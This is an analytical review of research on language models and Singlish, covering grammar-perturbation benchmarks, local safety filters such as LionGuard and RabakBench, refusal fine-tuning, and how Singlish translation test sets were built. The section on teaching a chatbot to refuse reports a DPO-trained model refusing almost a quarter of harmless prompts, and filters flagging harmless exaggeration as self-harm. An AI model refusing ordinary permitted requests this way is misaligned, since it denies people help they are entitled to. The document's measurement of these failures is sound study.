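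| Filters that clean the training text | A program that discards badly written web pages also discards Singlish forum threads | Two models that differ only in the filter differ on Singlish |
| Words split into meaningless pieces | The model reads *kaypoh* as something like "k", "ay" and "poh" | Misspellings do a lot of damage, and keeping Singlish words whole helps |
| Instruction data in standard English | A chatbot has practised answering requests only in standard English | The model copes with Singlish text but handles Singlish requests badly |
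| Missing local knowledge | The model doesn't know what applying for a flat means to a couple | The model still fails when the question is in standard English |

These causes overlap. Language models read text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. A model that sees *kaypoh* often enough can learn what its fragments mean together, so splitting probably matters most for rare words and words with many spellings. Filters make Singlish even scarcer in the training data. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that content filters can exclude English that is neither standard American nor standard British, but does not test this. A direct test would be expensive because it requires training the same model twice, with and without the filters.

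### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity is higher when the model gave lower probabilities to the words that actually came next. For a sentence of *n* words, it is 1 divided by the *n*th root of the product of the words' probabilities. The table uses invented probabilities for two sentences with the same meaning.

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
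|---|---|---|---|
| He is confused | 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.001 | 10 |
| He very blur | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 0.000001 | 100 |

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On the Singlish sentence, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among a hundred.

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, measured perplexity on quiz and exam questions before and after a program changed their grammar to imitate six varieties of English. The changes raised perplexity substantially, and most of all for Singlish. This is consistent with models having seen too little Singlish, but the result was likely with the model they used, because its training text, which is public, does not appear to contain sentences altered in this way. The program also makes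 more changes when imitating Singlish than when imitating the other varieties. It altered 9,323 of 9,348 yes-or-no questions for Singlish but only 3,656 for Chicano English, the variety on which models usually lost the least accuracy.

Perplexity doesn't measure understanding. A model could assign a low probability to "He very blur" and still translate it correctly. "I send you home" uses ordinary English words in an ordinary order, so its perplexity would probably be low even for a model that misreads this offer to take someone home as a dismissal.

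### Singlish grammar with English words

Ziems and colleagues built Multi-VALUE, the program that altered the questions, to rewrite standard American English using 189 grammatical features from the eWAVE atlas. If eWAVE rates a feature as pervasive or obligatory in a variety, the program uses it wherever it can. It uses rare features 30 per cent of the time and those in between 60 per cent. It doesn't add local vocabulary or change what the questions are about, so any loss in accuracy comes from grammar, not from loanwords or a lack of knowledge about Singapore.

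Ziems and colleagues tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa on CoQA, a test in which a model reads a passage and answers a series of linked questions about it. They then trained both models on questions with Singlish grammar and tested them again. A perfect score is 100.

| | Standard questions | Singlish grammar |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on standard questions | 77.2 | 61.5 |
| BERT, trained on Singlish grammar | 75.7 | 74.7 |
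| RoBERTa, trained on standard questions | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa, trained on Singlish grammar | 81.5 | 80.2 |

Singlish caused the largest losses of the five varieties in this test. Ziems and colleagues report losses of 25.4 per cent for BERT and 18.9 per cent for RoBERTa, but they divided the drop by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the losses are 20 and 16 per cent.

Training on the altered questions recovered most of the lost performance and only slightly reduced performance on standard English. This is good evidence that the models did badly because they had not been trained on such grammar, and that they could learn it. But the same program generated both the training and test questions, so the models may have partly learned patterns specific to that program.

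Those habits probably differ from how people use Singlish. Because eWAVE rates the *give* passive as pervasive, the program uses it for every suitable passive, although Bao and Wee found it much rarer than *kena*. Singlish was not among the ten varieties whose speakers checked the program's output. Indian English speakers, whose variety also differs a great deal from American English, found mistakes in about a third of the altered questions. BERT scored 72.3 on their corrected questions and 70.8 on the program's own version, so for Indian English the program made the test slightly too hard. Pan and colleagues cite research with the opposite result for African American English, where models' scores fell more on sentences people had written. Real Singlish could therefore be easier or harder for a model than this imitation, and it would also include loanwords and particles.

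Pan and colleagues gave three newer models questions altered to use Singlish grammar, but left the answer options and supporting passages in standard English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the standard and Singlish versions of the questions.

| | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from Google users | 71.3, then 66.5 | 85.4, then 79.8 | 87.7, then 84.6 |
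| Science exam questions | 94.3, then 91.7 | 96.6, then 94.7 | 97.7, then 96.1 |
| Questions on 57 subjects | 34.1, then 34.1 | 61.3, then 58.5 | 71.5, then 68.7 |

Pan and colleagues report a fall in accuracy of up to 20 per cent, which sounds much worse than these figures because it counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. In the 57-subject test, Gemma got 21.6 per cent of those questions wrong when they were reworded, but its overall score did not change because it correctly answered others that it had missed before. Gemma answered only 34.1 per cent of questions correctly, with four options for each, so many of its original correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and almost any rewording would have changed some of them. The overall scores are a better guide, and they fell by 0 to 5.6 points.

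Pan and colleagues also applied the features one at a time. Adding *can or not* to a question lowered scores by 3.0 points on average, and the *give* passive, which reverses who appears to have done what, lowered them by 2.7. Dropping prepositions lowered scores by only 1.2 points but was possible in 28,036 questions, compared with 895 for the *give* passive. Combining features can lower scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. Three common features are dropping prepositions, dropping "is" before a noun, and using *one* where standard English has "that" or "who". On the 4,452 questions where all three were possible, they lowered scores by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 points separately but by 2.0 points together.

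GPT-4o-mini correctly chose "radioactivity" when asked "Alpha emission is a type of what?", but it chose "radiation" when the program removed "is".

Pan and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to newer or larger models. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on the leading models of late 2026. The gap on those models may be small, since GPT-4o-mini never lost more than 3.1 points.

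### Local insults and harmless talk

Filters for harmful text have to recognise insults, so they are a better test of whether a model knows Singapore's words and habits than questions with altered grammar, which don't reveal this. Developers use these filters on forums and around chatbots, typically to estimate how likely a message is to be harmful. General filters include OpenAI's Moderation, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit, and Meta's LlamaGuard.

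These filters miss local insults in Singlish and flag harmless talk. One slur against Indian nationals is the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, which a filter trained mostly on American comments is unlikely to recognise as an insult. Someone who threatens to "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) is usually just frustrated. The human labellers for *Lost in Localization* recognised this, but most filters treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. A filter that hasn't learned this local habit of exaggeration will take the words literally. Some caution is reasonable, since a few people who type this may mean it, but *Lost in Localization* warns that people whose ordinary Singlish keeps setting off filters may switch to standard English.

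GovTech built the first LionGuard to reduce both kinds of mistake. Foo and Khoo took half of their 138,000 forum comments from threads likely to contain abuse, because they discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words. They took the other half at random from the rest. GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 labelled each comment for seven kinds of harm, including hate, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. Foo and Khoo trained the filter to separate safe from unsafe comments using only those on which all three models agreed. About 6 per cent of the comments were unsafe.

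Each filter's score combines the share of flagged comments that really are unsafe (precision) with the share of unsafe comments that the filter catches (recall), across every possible level of strictness. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that guesses scores below 0.1 on data like this. LionGuard scored 0.819, OpenAI's filter 0.675, Perspective 0.588 and LlamaGuard 0.459.

LionGuard did better because it missed fewer unsafe comments. At the usual setting, it caught 81 per cent of them, compared with 56 per cent for OpenAI's filter. But 37 per cent of the comments it flagged were harmless, compared with 26 per cent of those OpenAI's filter flagged.

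The comparison also favours LionGuard because language models labelled both its training and its test comments, so LionGuard, unlike the other filters, had been trained on the labelling standard used in the test. Foo and Khoo checked the labels against people. They hired 95 workers who understood Singlish, with three workers labelling each of 11,997 comments. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 52.9 per cent of the time. Where the workers were unanimous and the models were too, their labels matched 94.1 per cent of the time, but this covers only 3,332 comments, presumably the clearest ones.

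### Sentences with known answers

*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of this uncertainty by using sentences written to be either hateful or harmless. Of its 21,152 test sentences, 7,023 are in Singlish, and the rest are in Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Many come in contrasting types, such as those that use a swearword against a group of people and those that use one to complain about noisy sirens. ChatGPT translated more than half of the Singlish templates from HateCheck, an English test, and translators checked them. People wrote most of the rest by hand. Native speakers then labelled a sample, and Ng and colleagues dropped the sentences on which the labellers disagreed with the intended label or with each other.

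Five small models trained to detect hate speech in English, Mandarin and Malay correctly identified 84.2 per cent of harmless Singlish sentences but only 45.5 per cent of hateful ones. Their average score on the Singlish sentences was 0.507, only slightly below the 0.535 on the original HateCheck, which is in standard English, so most of their weakness had nothing to do with Singlish.

Ng and colleagues report a bigger difference for harmless sentences that mention a group, with scores of 0.598 in Singlish and 0.799 in standard English for one type. This difference comes mostly from how the score is calculated. The score averages one mark for hateful sentences and one for harmless sentences. This part of the test has no hateful sentences, so a model that wrongly flags even one sentence gets zero for the hateful half and about 0.5 overall. Every model got at least 98 per cent of these Singlish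 sentences right.

Training on Southeast Asian languages did not guarantee that a model could detect hate speech in Singlish. SEA-LION, a Singaporean model trained on text in ten of the region's languages, detected 2.3 per cent of hateful Singlish sentences, while the general model Mistral detected 80.1 per cent. SEA-LION also did badly on hate speech in ordinary English, so Singlish was probably not the reason for its low score.

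### RabakBench and the second LionGuard

*Lost in Localization* introduces RabakBench (*rabak* means "extreme"), which has 1,341 Singlish messages and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Many of the messages are forum comments, some reworded as requests to a chatbot. Another 293 came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote messages to fool five existing filters, and a person removed any that sounded unnatural. Three language models labelled every message for six kinds of harm by majority vote. These models had agreed most closely with six Singlish-speaking experts on 50 examples.

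*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asia, criticizes RabakBench for containing mostly messages between people rather than messages to a chatbot. This is true of the forum comments, though the reworded comments partly address the problem.

The table gives F1 scores on the Singlish messages in RabakBench. F1 combines precision and recall at a single setting. The scores for the two LionGuards and OpenAI come from *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *Lost in Localization*. The score for flagging every message is instead calculated from the share of unsafe messages, 76.6 per cent.

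| Filter | F1 on Singlish |
|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 |
| Flagging every message | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 79.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.5 |
| First LionGuard | 58.4 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 54.8 |
| DuoGuard | 42.3 |
| Perspective | 37.8 |

More than three-quarters of the messages in RabakBench are unsafe, so a program that flagged every message would get a higher F1 score than any of the general filters. F1 here mainly rewards filters that miss few unsafe messages and hardly penalises the false alarms about harmless exaggeration that *Lost in Localization* rightly warns about. Scores on the harmless messages alone would be more useful.

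*Lost in Localization* stresses that WildGuard scored 86.1 on standard English tests and only 47.3 on RabakBench. The RabakBench score is an average over four languages, including Tamil, on which WildGuard scored 2.3. On Singlish, WildGuard lost only about seven points, and even that drop may reflect a harder test, since some of the messages were included because they fooled other filters.

The first LionGuard did worse on RabakBench than several general filters. This may be partly because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had tried to fool it and four other filters, and because RabakBench defines harm differently than LionGuard does. Still, LionGuard was trained on 138,000 local comments and evidently did not learn to handle all local abuse.

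LionGuard 2 did much better with 26,207 training texts, of which 20,333 are forum comments. It uses an OpenAI model to turn each message into a list of numbers, and a small classifier that trains in under two minutes. But the same researchers made LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, and the same three language models labelled the data for both. As with the first LionGuard, some of LionGuard 2's lead probably comes from learning the labellers' judgement. It also beat OpenAI's filter, by 98.8 to 89.6, on the Singlish sentences in SGHateCheck, which was labelled by a different method.

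Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with six other companies' filters, which scored between 55 and 70 on RabakBench's Singlish text. The comparison leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the strongest general filters in the table. Gpt-oss-safeguard received RabakBench's definitions of harm as written instructions, which gave it an advantage over filters that use their own definitions, but its score still suggests that a general model can detect much of the harm in Singlish if told what to look for.

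### Teaching a chatbot to refuse

A chatbot has to decide how to respond to a message, not just label it as a filter does. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained a version of SEA-LION to respond safely to offensive Singlish. Their starting model had 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was based on Meta's Llama 3, adapted to Southeast Asian languages. They note that languages other than English made up only 3 per cent of the examples that taught Llama 3 to follow instructions.

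Their training set had 25,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They made the prompts by inserting forum comments into templates that resemble requests to a chatbot, and GPT-4o wrote polite refusals for the harmful ones. They compared three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single replies marked good or bad, so it can also learn from the harmless prompts, which had good replies but no bad ones.

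The test used another 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless prompts. LionGuard classified the replies as toxic or non-toxic, and a separate program detected refusals. All results are percentages.

| | Toxic replies to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
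| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |

Lim and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO, and say that it cut toxicity in Singlish by 99 per cent. Their own measure of toxic replies fell from 50.5 to 8.7 per cent, a reduction of 83 per cent. The 99 per cent figure seems to be based on the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, which fell from 90.7 to 0.4 per cent.

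However, 83 per cent may be too low. If the model refused 99.6 per cent of harmful prompts, nearly all of the replies that still counted as toxic must also have been counted as refusals. LionGuard may have flagged them for repeating an offensive word from the prompt, or the other program may have mistaken some rude replies for refusals. Someone would have to read a sample to find out.

After DPO training on only harmful prompts, where refusing was always right, the model refused almost a quarter of harmless prompts. KTO caused a similar problem (30.6 per cent) when Lim and colleagues restricted it to the same harmful prompts. Including harmless examples therefore mattered more than the choice of method. The same would probably apply to exaggerations like the one about the MRT track, since a model trained only on harmful uses of an expression has not learned to allow harmless ones.

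Training with the recommended method also lowered scores on general tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following by an average of 2.9 per cent. Toxic replies to offensive statements in standard English became rarer too, falling from 19.5 to 5.9 per cent.

That last result complicates the explanation that chatbots misbehave in Singlish because their instruction data is in standard English. The model had no specific safety training in any language before the experiment, so its poor initial performance can't be due to Singlish alone. A better test would train one copy of the model on refusals in standard English and another on refusals in Singlish, then compare their responses to Singlish prompts.

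### What local text adds

Tan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a lack of Singlish examples matters. They trained the same type of classifier on different data, and its average F1 was 45.3 with public English data alone, 80.3 with Singapore forum comments alone, and 81.5 with both. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since LionGuard 2's final training set has more than five times as many forum comments as public English texts.

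The same researchers indirectly tested the effect of breaking up words by adding random typing errors to RabakBench's Singlish messages, which would split many words into unfamiliar tokens. The score of OpenAI's filter fell from 64.0 to 52.2, but LionGuard 2's fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, even though it also uses an OpenAI model to process text. Unfamiliar fragments are therefore not in themselves an obstacle for a classifier trained on suitable examples. The first LionGuard's score rose from 58.4 to 64.2. The errors can't have helped it understand the messages, but they may have made it flag more of them, which raises scores on RabakBench.

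Local text is much less useful without a strong general model. Foo and Khoo tried SingBERT, which was trained on Singlish and Manglish text, to process the comments in their filter. It scored 0.194, while BGE, a larger and more modern general model, scored 0.819 with the same labelled comments. But SingBERT beat GPT-4.1 in Jung's particle test, so the better model depends on the task. Filling in *lah* or *lor* requires familiarity with how Singaporeans write, while detecting abuse also requires a good grasp of what people mean.

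Fine-tuning on Singlish can even make a model worse at writing Singlish. *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language* reports how similar messages written by several models were to real Singlish, with higher scores meaning more authentic. With a plain prompt, fine-tuning raised a Qwen model's score from 0.168 to 0.668, but a Mistral model's only from 0.367 to 0.437. With each of three more elaborate ways of prompting, the Mistral model scored lower after fine-tuning than before, in one case falling from 0.523 to 0.283.

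## How the Singlish-to-English test sets were made

To measure how well a model translates Singlish, researchers need messages that people have already translated. Four groups have published such sets since 2022. Liu and colleagues paired 22,000 text messages with standard English versions and kept 1,000 pairs for testing. *SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes a set called Singlish2English in a larger collection of tests. Ng and Chan had 300 messages translated. *Singlish to English Translation with Precision* (Kumar, Ang and colleagues, 2026) adds a translation set called SEAT and a second dataset that labels the language of each word.

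The table compares the three older sets.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Ng and Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the Singlish | Text messages | Not stated | Text messages |
| Age | No later than March 2015 | No later than 2023 | No later than March 2015 |
| Size | 20,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for tuning, 1,000 for testing | 546 | 300 |
| Translators | Six linguists | A*STAR staff and PhD students | Three native speakers with degrees |
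| Target | American English that a foreign high-school student could follow | "Standard English" | Formal English, as on news and government sites |
| Instruction | Change as little as possible, at three levels | Not stated | Change as little as possible |
| Context | The rest of the conversation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Availability | On request | Public | Public |

### Old messages, not all from Singapore

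Liu and colleagues, and Ng and Chan, both used the same National University of Singapore collection of text messages as Jung's particle test. A student started the collection in 2003, and the university resumed collecting in October 2010. The distributed copy dates from 9 March 2015, according to the release note reproduced in Gitstar Ranking's *NUS SMS Corpus*, so its newest messages are more than eleven years old.

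The age of the messages affects their spelling. In June 2012, 35.3 per cent of the people who had contributed English messages typed by pressing a number key several times for each letter, and only 26.0 per cent used a full keyboard. Shortening "around the school" to "ard e sch" saved many key presses. Singaporeans with modern phones probably use fewer such abbreviations, so a model could struggle with these spellings and still cope well with Singlish as people type it now.

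A bigger problem is who wrote the messages. Liu and colleagues describe the writers as Singaporeans and university students, but the collectors also paid for messages through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 41,790 English messages gathered between October 2010 and June 2012, 62.5 per cent came from Singapore, 19.6 per cent from India and 9.9 per cent from the United States. Twenty-four local contributors sent 28,227 of them. A set drawn from this collection is therefore likely to include messages that aren't Singlish, and much of the real Singlish reflects the habits of those 24 people.

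Liu and colleagues print a translation of one message that begins "Hehe cumi dnt mind much for litle quarels in ua lyf" and goes on to offer comfort about joy and sadness, with zeros in place of some letters. Nothing in it is Singlish. It resembles the greetings and inspirational quotes that some Mechanical Turk workers had copied from websites when the collectors asked them for their own messages.

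Wang and colleagues don't say where their Singlish came from, but their published example looks like an online comment about food. Foo and Ng used Reddit posts for their translation experiment. A newer source of Singlish, described in NUS News' *Singlish goes digital*, is a collection of students' private WhatsApp chats. The linguist Hiramoto built it up over several years, and it now has nearly 10.6 million words.

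### Selecting by perplexity and by length

Liu and colleagues started with about 56,000 messages. Removing duplicates and anything shorter than 20 characters left 45,000. They then used GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, to measure each message's perplexity, or how unexpected its wording was. They kept the messages with above-average perplexity because these differed most from ordinary English.

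But GPT-2 assigns low probability to many things besides Singlish. The spelling "f0reva" in the message about quarrels is very unlikely in ordinary English, and so is a sentence written entirely in Tamil. A short exchange of ordinary-looking sentences like "I send you home" could fall below the average and be removed. The filter probably favours unusual spelling and rare loanwords over English words with local meanings, even though these are more likely to mislead an outsider.

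It also discards messages that are only slightly Singlish, which are probably common in everyday texting. The remaining messages are useful for training a translator, which needs many difficult examples, but a score on them doesn't show how well a model would handle a typical conversation.

The length limit removes some of the most compressed Singlish. Liu and colleagues use "makan where?" (12 characters) and "Call aint going." (16 characters) to explain difficult translations, but the limit would exclude both unless they came from longer messages.

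Ng and Chan set a much higher minimum, choosing 300 messages at random from those with more than 20 words, although the English messages collected up to June 2012 averaged about 11. This excludes short replies such as "Can or not?", where the reader has to work out from the previous message what the reply refers to. A long message often supplies its own context. For example, the student who complains about a school tour first explains that the message is about the first day of school.

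Longer messages also have more room for loanwords and for several languages at once, so the limit makes the set harder in one way and easier in another. Choosing at random keeps the slightly Singlish messages that the perplexity filter discards, but it also lets in messages that are hardly Singlish. One asks "when do you need the 2 people?" and whether it is for the same exhibition "on this coming weekend". Ng and Chan present it as an example of Singlish dropping a verb, because "happening" could come after "exhibition". Standard English doesn't need it there either, and the only unusual word is "on".

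### Three levels of editing

Liu and colleagues asked their linguists to edit each message in three steps, starting with single words and ending with the meaning of whole phrases.

| Level | What the linguist changes | Singlish | Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Typing errors, abbreviations, and loanwords with a one-word equivalent | gahmen | government |
| Syntax | Missing pronouns, missing "be", word order and punctuation | A bit late lah, I came there. | I came there a bit late. |
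| Meaning | Local expressions, some particles, and phrases in other languages | Call aint going. | The call is not coming through. |

Even the first level can require understanding the sentence. "Goooood" means "good" in "U r so goooood" but "God" in "oh my goooood!" The same word can also belong to different levels. Translating *makan* on its own only takes replacing the word, but "makan where?" needs rewriting.

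The linguists did not correct tenses if the context didn't show when something happened. They reworded a message to reflect its particle only when the particle added more than weak emphasis. They did this for *hor*, so "I go can hor" became "Is it alright for me to go?" They treated *mah* as weak emphasis, so "Lol that is my lunch timing mah" became "Lol that is my lunch time", which loses the suggestion that the other person should have known. A model's translation that used "obviously" for *mah* would be closer to the original than the reference translation.

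This scheme treats translating Singlish and tidying up text messages as one task, which makes sense for someone who wants readable English. But it makes the set less useful for testing knowledge of Singlish, because text like "Yup... Okay. Cya tmr", which opens one message, needs only spelling changes. Liu and colleagues don't report how many messages needed each level of editing. Those counts would show how much of the set is about Singlish and how much is about abbreviations.

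Liang, Vo and colleagues later used finer categories in *Colloquial Singaporean English Style Transfer with Fine-Grained Explainable Control*, labelling pairs of informal and formal sentences for six aspects: syntax, lexical borrowing, pragmatics (meaning that depends on the situation), pronunciation, emoticons and punctuation, and code-switching. These labels could let a researcher separate a missing full stop from a missing "is", which Liu and colleagues assign to the same level.

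### Small changes and formal English

Ng and Chan also told their translators to change as little as possible and to paraphrase only when the meaning required it. *Limpeh ga li gong* (2024), a study of grammatical labelling, used the same rule for the 92 Singlish sentences that two native speakers translated. The rule makes translators less likely to add their own ideas, but it can also leave in wording that isn't standard English. Some of the published references contain such wording.

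Ng and Chan's reference for the message about the school tour includes "they will bring us to tour the school", where "take us on a tour of the school" would be more natural. Liu and colleagues translate "s quite 4 me" as "It is quite for me", which is incomplete. The sender's next sentence, "U dun find it accurate meh", shows that the missing word is "accurate". Elsewhere they change more than necessary, translating "very hot" weather as "very warm". They translate *ta pau* as "take-away", although their target is American English and Americans say "takeout".

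The groups also treat laughter differently. Liu and colleagues usually keep "haha" and "lol". Ng and Chan's reference for the message about the booked slots drops both and begins "I did not have a choice", which sounds like a formal explanation, although the sender was laughing about it. Both sets come from the same collection, so the two groups could give the same message quite different references.

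Wang and colleagues' example, which praises someone's choice of food, shows a third approach. In it, *maggi goreng* is fried instant noodles, *shiok* means very enjoyable and *sedap* is Malay for "delicious".

| Singlish | Reference |
|---|---|
| Wah this one damn shiok and underrated. | Wow, this is super enjoyable and underrated. |
| The maggi goreng also damn sedap. | The Maggi Goreng is damn delicious. |
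| Bro you got refined taste | Brother, you have got a refined taste |

The translator turned the first "damn" into "super" but kept the second, and left out "also". Most English speakers would understand "Bro", and changing it to "Brother" makes a friendly comment sound solemn. The translator left *Maggi goreng* as it is, so a model can match the reference without knowing what the dish is. The example has three sentences, although Wang and colleagues count their 546 items as sentences.

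They list Singlish2English under "Multicultural and Multilingual Understanding" because they think translating Singlish requires a deep understanding of local practices. The same heading covers multiple-choice questions about life in four countries, including one on which of four Singapore drinks has the most calories. To answer it, a model has to know that *siew dai* means less sugar and that ordinary *kopi* (coffee) comes with condensed milk.

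### Who is going back?

Singlish often leaves out the subject, so Liu and colleagues kept the messages in their original order and let the linguists read the rest of the conversation. The linguists gave each translation a confidence score from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues excluded messages that scored 0, which meant that the necessary context was missing or the whole message was in another language. This removes some messages that no model could reasonably translate, but it also makes the set tidier than real conversation.

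Context may not have prevented every mistake. One message reads "Still eating. Got free mcflurry. U leh, going back liao.." and its reference translation ends "What about you? I am going back." Someone who is still eating is unlikely to be on the way back, so the sender is probably asking "What about you? Are you going back already?" When Liu and colleagues describe the three levels, they quote the end of this message with an "i" before "going", which supports their translation. Either the two versions come from different messages or somebody added the word. If the version without "i" is the original, a model's correct translation would differ from the reference.

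Ng and Chan point out that native speakers use earlier messages to work out who is doing what, and that models don't have this information. But they chose their 300 messages individually and don't mention showing their translators the surrounding conversations, so some of their reference translations may also be guesses.

### Labels for languages

Ng and Chan's translators marked every phrase that wasn't English and named its language. Kumar and colleagues (2026) labelled individual words instead, which makes it easier to see exactly where a sentence switches language and avoids arguments about where a phrase begins and ends. With word labels, it can still be unclear which language a word like *lao* belongs to.

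Ng and Chan label "matter pata nai tha" as Indonesian, which is almost certainly wrong. It reads as Hindi for "didn't know about the matter". Their list of languages did not include Hindi, so the translators could not have chosen the right label without adding one. A model that answered "Hindi" would disagree with the official label, and so would one that answered "Malay", which is closely related to Indonesian.

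Ng and Chan also write that Hindi is constantly mixed into Singlish, probably because the collection includes messages from India. Hindi isn't a main source of Singlish vocabulary, and most Indian Singaporeans have roots in southern India, where people speak other languages. The list also has no label for Tamil, which did contribute to Singlish.

Labels for the particles are less clear. Ng and Chan list *liao* as Chinese, although it is usually traced to Hokkien, which has its own label. Their glossary lists *sia* as Hokkien, although it comes from Malay.

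### A Monday on the wrong date

The message about the school tour announces a meeting on "mon 4 aug", but the reference translation has "monday 5th of August". The date in the Singlish is clear, so this is a mistake that Ng and Chan's translators missed when they checked one another's work. The message is probably from 2003, because 4 August was a Monday that year and the message contains the time "0845" in full, whereas the collectors later used a program that replaced times and longer numbers with codes. A model that copied the date correctly would differ from the reference on a detail that matters to anyone attending the meeting.

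Outsiders can find such mistakes because Ng and Chan published their data. Readers have to request Liu and colleagues' 1,000 test pairs, and the printed examples are too few to show how common errors are.

The original messages have been online since 2011, so language models may have been trained on them and on any translations published since. Liu and colleagues' training pairs also cover more than a third of the messages in the collection, so they could include about a hundred of Ng and Chan's 300 messages. A researcher who trains a model on Liu and colleagues' pairs should remove any shared messages before testing it on Ng and Chan's.

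## Translation experiments and what their scores show

Liu and colleagues translate "oh cat so cute" as "oh the cat is so cute". The translation adds only two words, so a program that returned the Singlish unchanged would get four of the six words right. The score such a program gets is called the copy baseline, and it is high for Singlish. A model's score means little unless the reader knows how far it is above that baseline.

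### How BLEU and BERTScore work

BLEU measures how many of the words and word sequences in a translation also appear in the reference translation. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of how multilingual models split text into tokens, gives BLEU's scale as 0 to 100. Ng and Chan write BLEU scores as fractions, so 36.3 becomes 0.363.

The full metric uses sequences of up to four words, but one-word and two-word sequences are enough to show how it works. The table scores two outputs against "oh the cat is so cute". One of them, "What a cute cat", is a sound translation that is worded differently.

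| | "oh cat so cute" (unchanged) | "what a cute cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words also in the reference | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Two-word sequences also in the reference | 1 of 3 ("so cute") | 0 of 3 |
| Length penalty | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0 |

The length penalty prevents a program from scoring well by writing only the few words most likely to be correct. If the output is shorter than the reference, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output. A six-word reference and a four-word output give a penalty of 0.61. The score is the penalty multiplied by the geometric mean of the fractions, which for two fractions is the square root of their product. Here the score is 0.61 × √(4/4 × 1/3) = 0.35.

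Outputs longer than the reference get no penalty, because the extra words already lower the fractions, so BLEU can change when the two texts swap places. If "oh cat so cute" is the reference and "oh the cat is so cute" is the output, the fractions are 4/6 and 1/5, and the score is 0.37.

If the score counted sequences of up to four words, the unchanged message would also score 0, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers usually avoid these zeros by adding up the counts for a whole test set before calculating the score.

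BERTScore compares meanings using the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words in context. For each word in the output, a program finds the most similar word in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. It then does the same for each word in the reference to get the recall, and the final score combines the two. BERTScore would count "cute" and "adorable" as a close match, though they don't match under BLEU. Swapping the output and the reference swaps precision and recall, so the combined score stays the same.

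One wrong word has little effect on an average over twenty words. Confusing "I" with "you" can reverse the meaning of a message, but the two pronouns are similar enough that BERTScore would hardly fall.

### How much came from Singlish

Liu and colleagues first scored the unchanged Singlish messages as a lower bound, then trained several models on their 20,000 pairs. The best were versions of BART, a model that learns by repairing damaged text. To help the models handle messy messages, the researchers removed or replaced letters and swapped neighbouring words in some of the training messages, which raised BLEU by about three points. The scores below are for models trained this way, except the one trained from scratch.

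| | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Singlish left unchanged | 35.6 | 72.2 |
| Model trained from scratch | 47.7 | 78.5 |
| BART-base, trained only to tidy English | 47.0 | 78.8 |
| BART-base, trained on English and Singlish | 57.8 | 86.5 |
| BART-large, trained on English and Singlish | 61.5 | 87.9 |

Two linguists' translations of the same 1,500 messages scored only 69.7 BLEU against each other, so 100 isn't a realistic target for a model. The best model closed about three-quarters of the gap between the score for leaving messages unchanged and 69.7. This estimate is rough because the 1,500 messages were not the test set.

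The third row of the table matters most for judging knowledge of Singlish. The model in that row learned from 8,000 English tweets and text messages with hand-corrected spelling, and it scored 11.4 points above the copy baseline. Adding the Singlish pairs raised the gain to 22.2 points, so about half of the improvement came from learning to tidy English. Some of those English messages may have been Singaporean, since Aw, who helped collect them in 2006, also worked on the Singlish study.

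BART's multilingual version scored 60.2, slightly worse than BART-large. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it doesn't support Hokkien or Malay, and because the Mandarin words in Singlish messages are written in Latin letters.

The researchers also tested whether their translator could help classify tweets as for something, against it, or taking no position. They passed English tweets through the translator, then trained two classifiers on the results. F1 rose from 70.0 to 71.2 for one classifier and from 71.1 to 72.7 for the other. They acknowledge that the tweets were not Singlish, so this is evidence that the translator can clean up informal English.

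The errors that Liu and colleagues print are more revealing about Singlish. These come from the best model.

| Singlish | Human translation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| walk pass also paiseh la | it will be embarrassing to walk past | walk pass also sorry |
| will ask simi kind of thing | What kind of thing will they ask? | I will ask some kind of thing |
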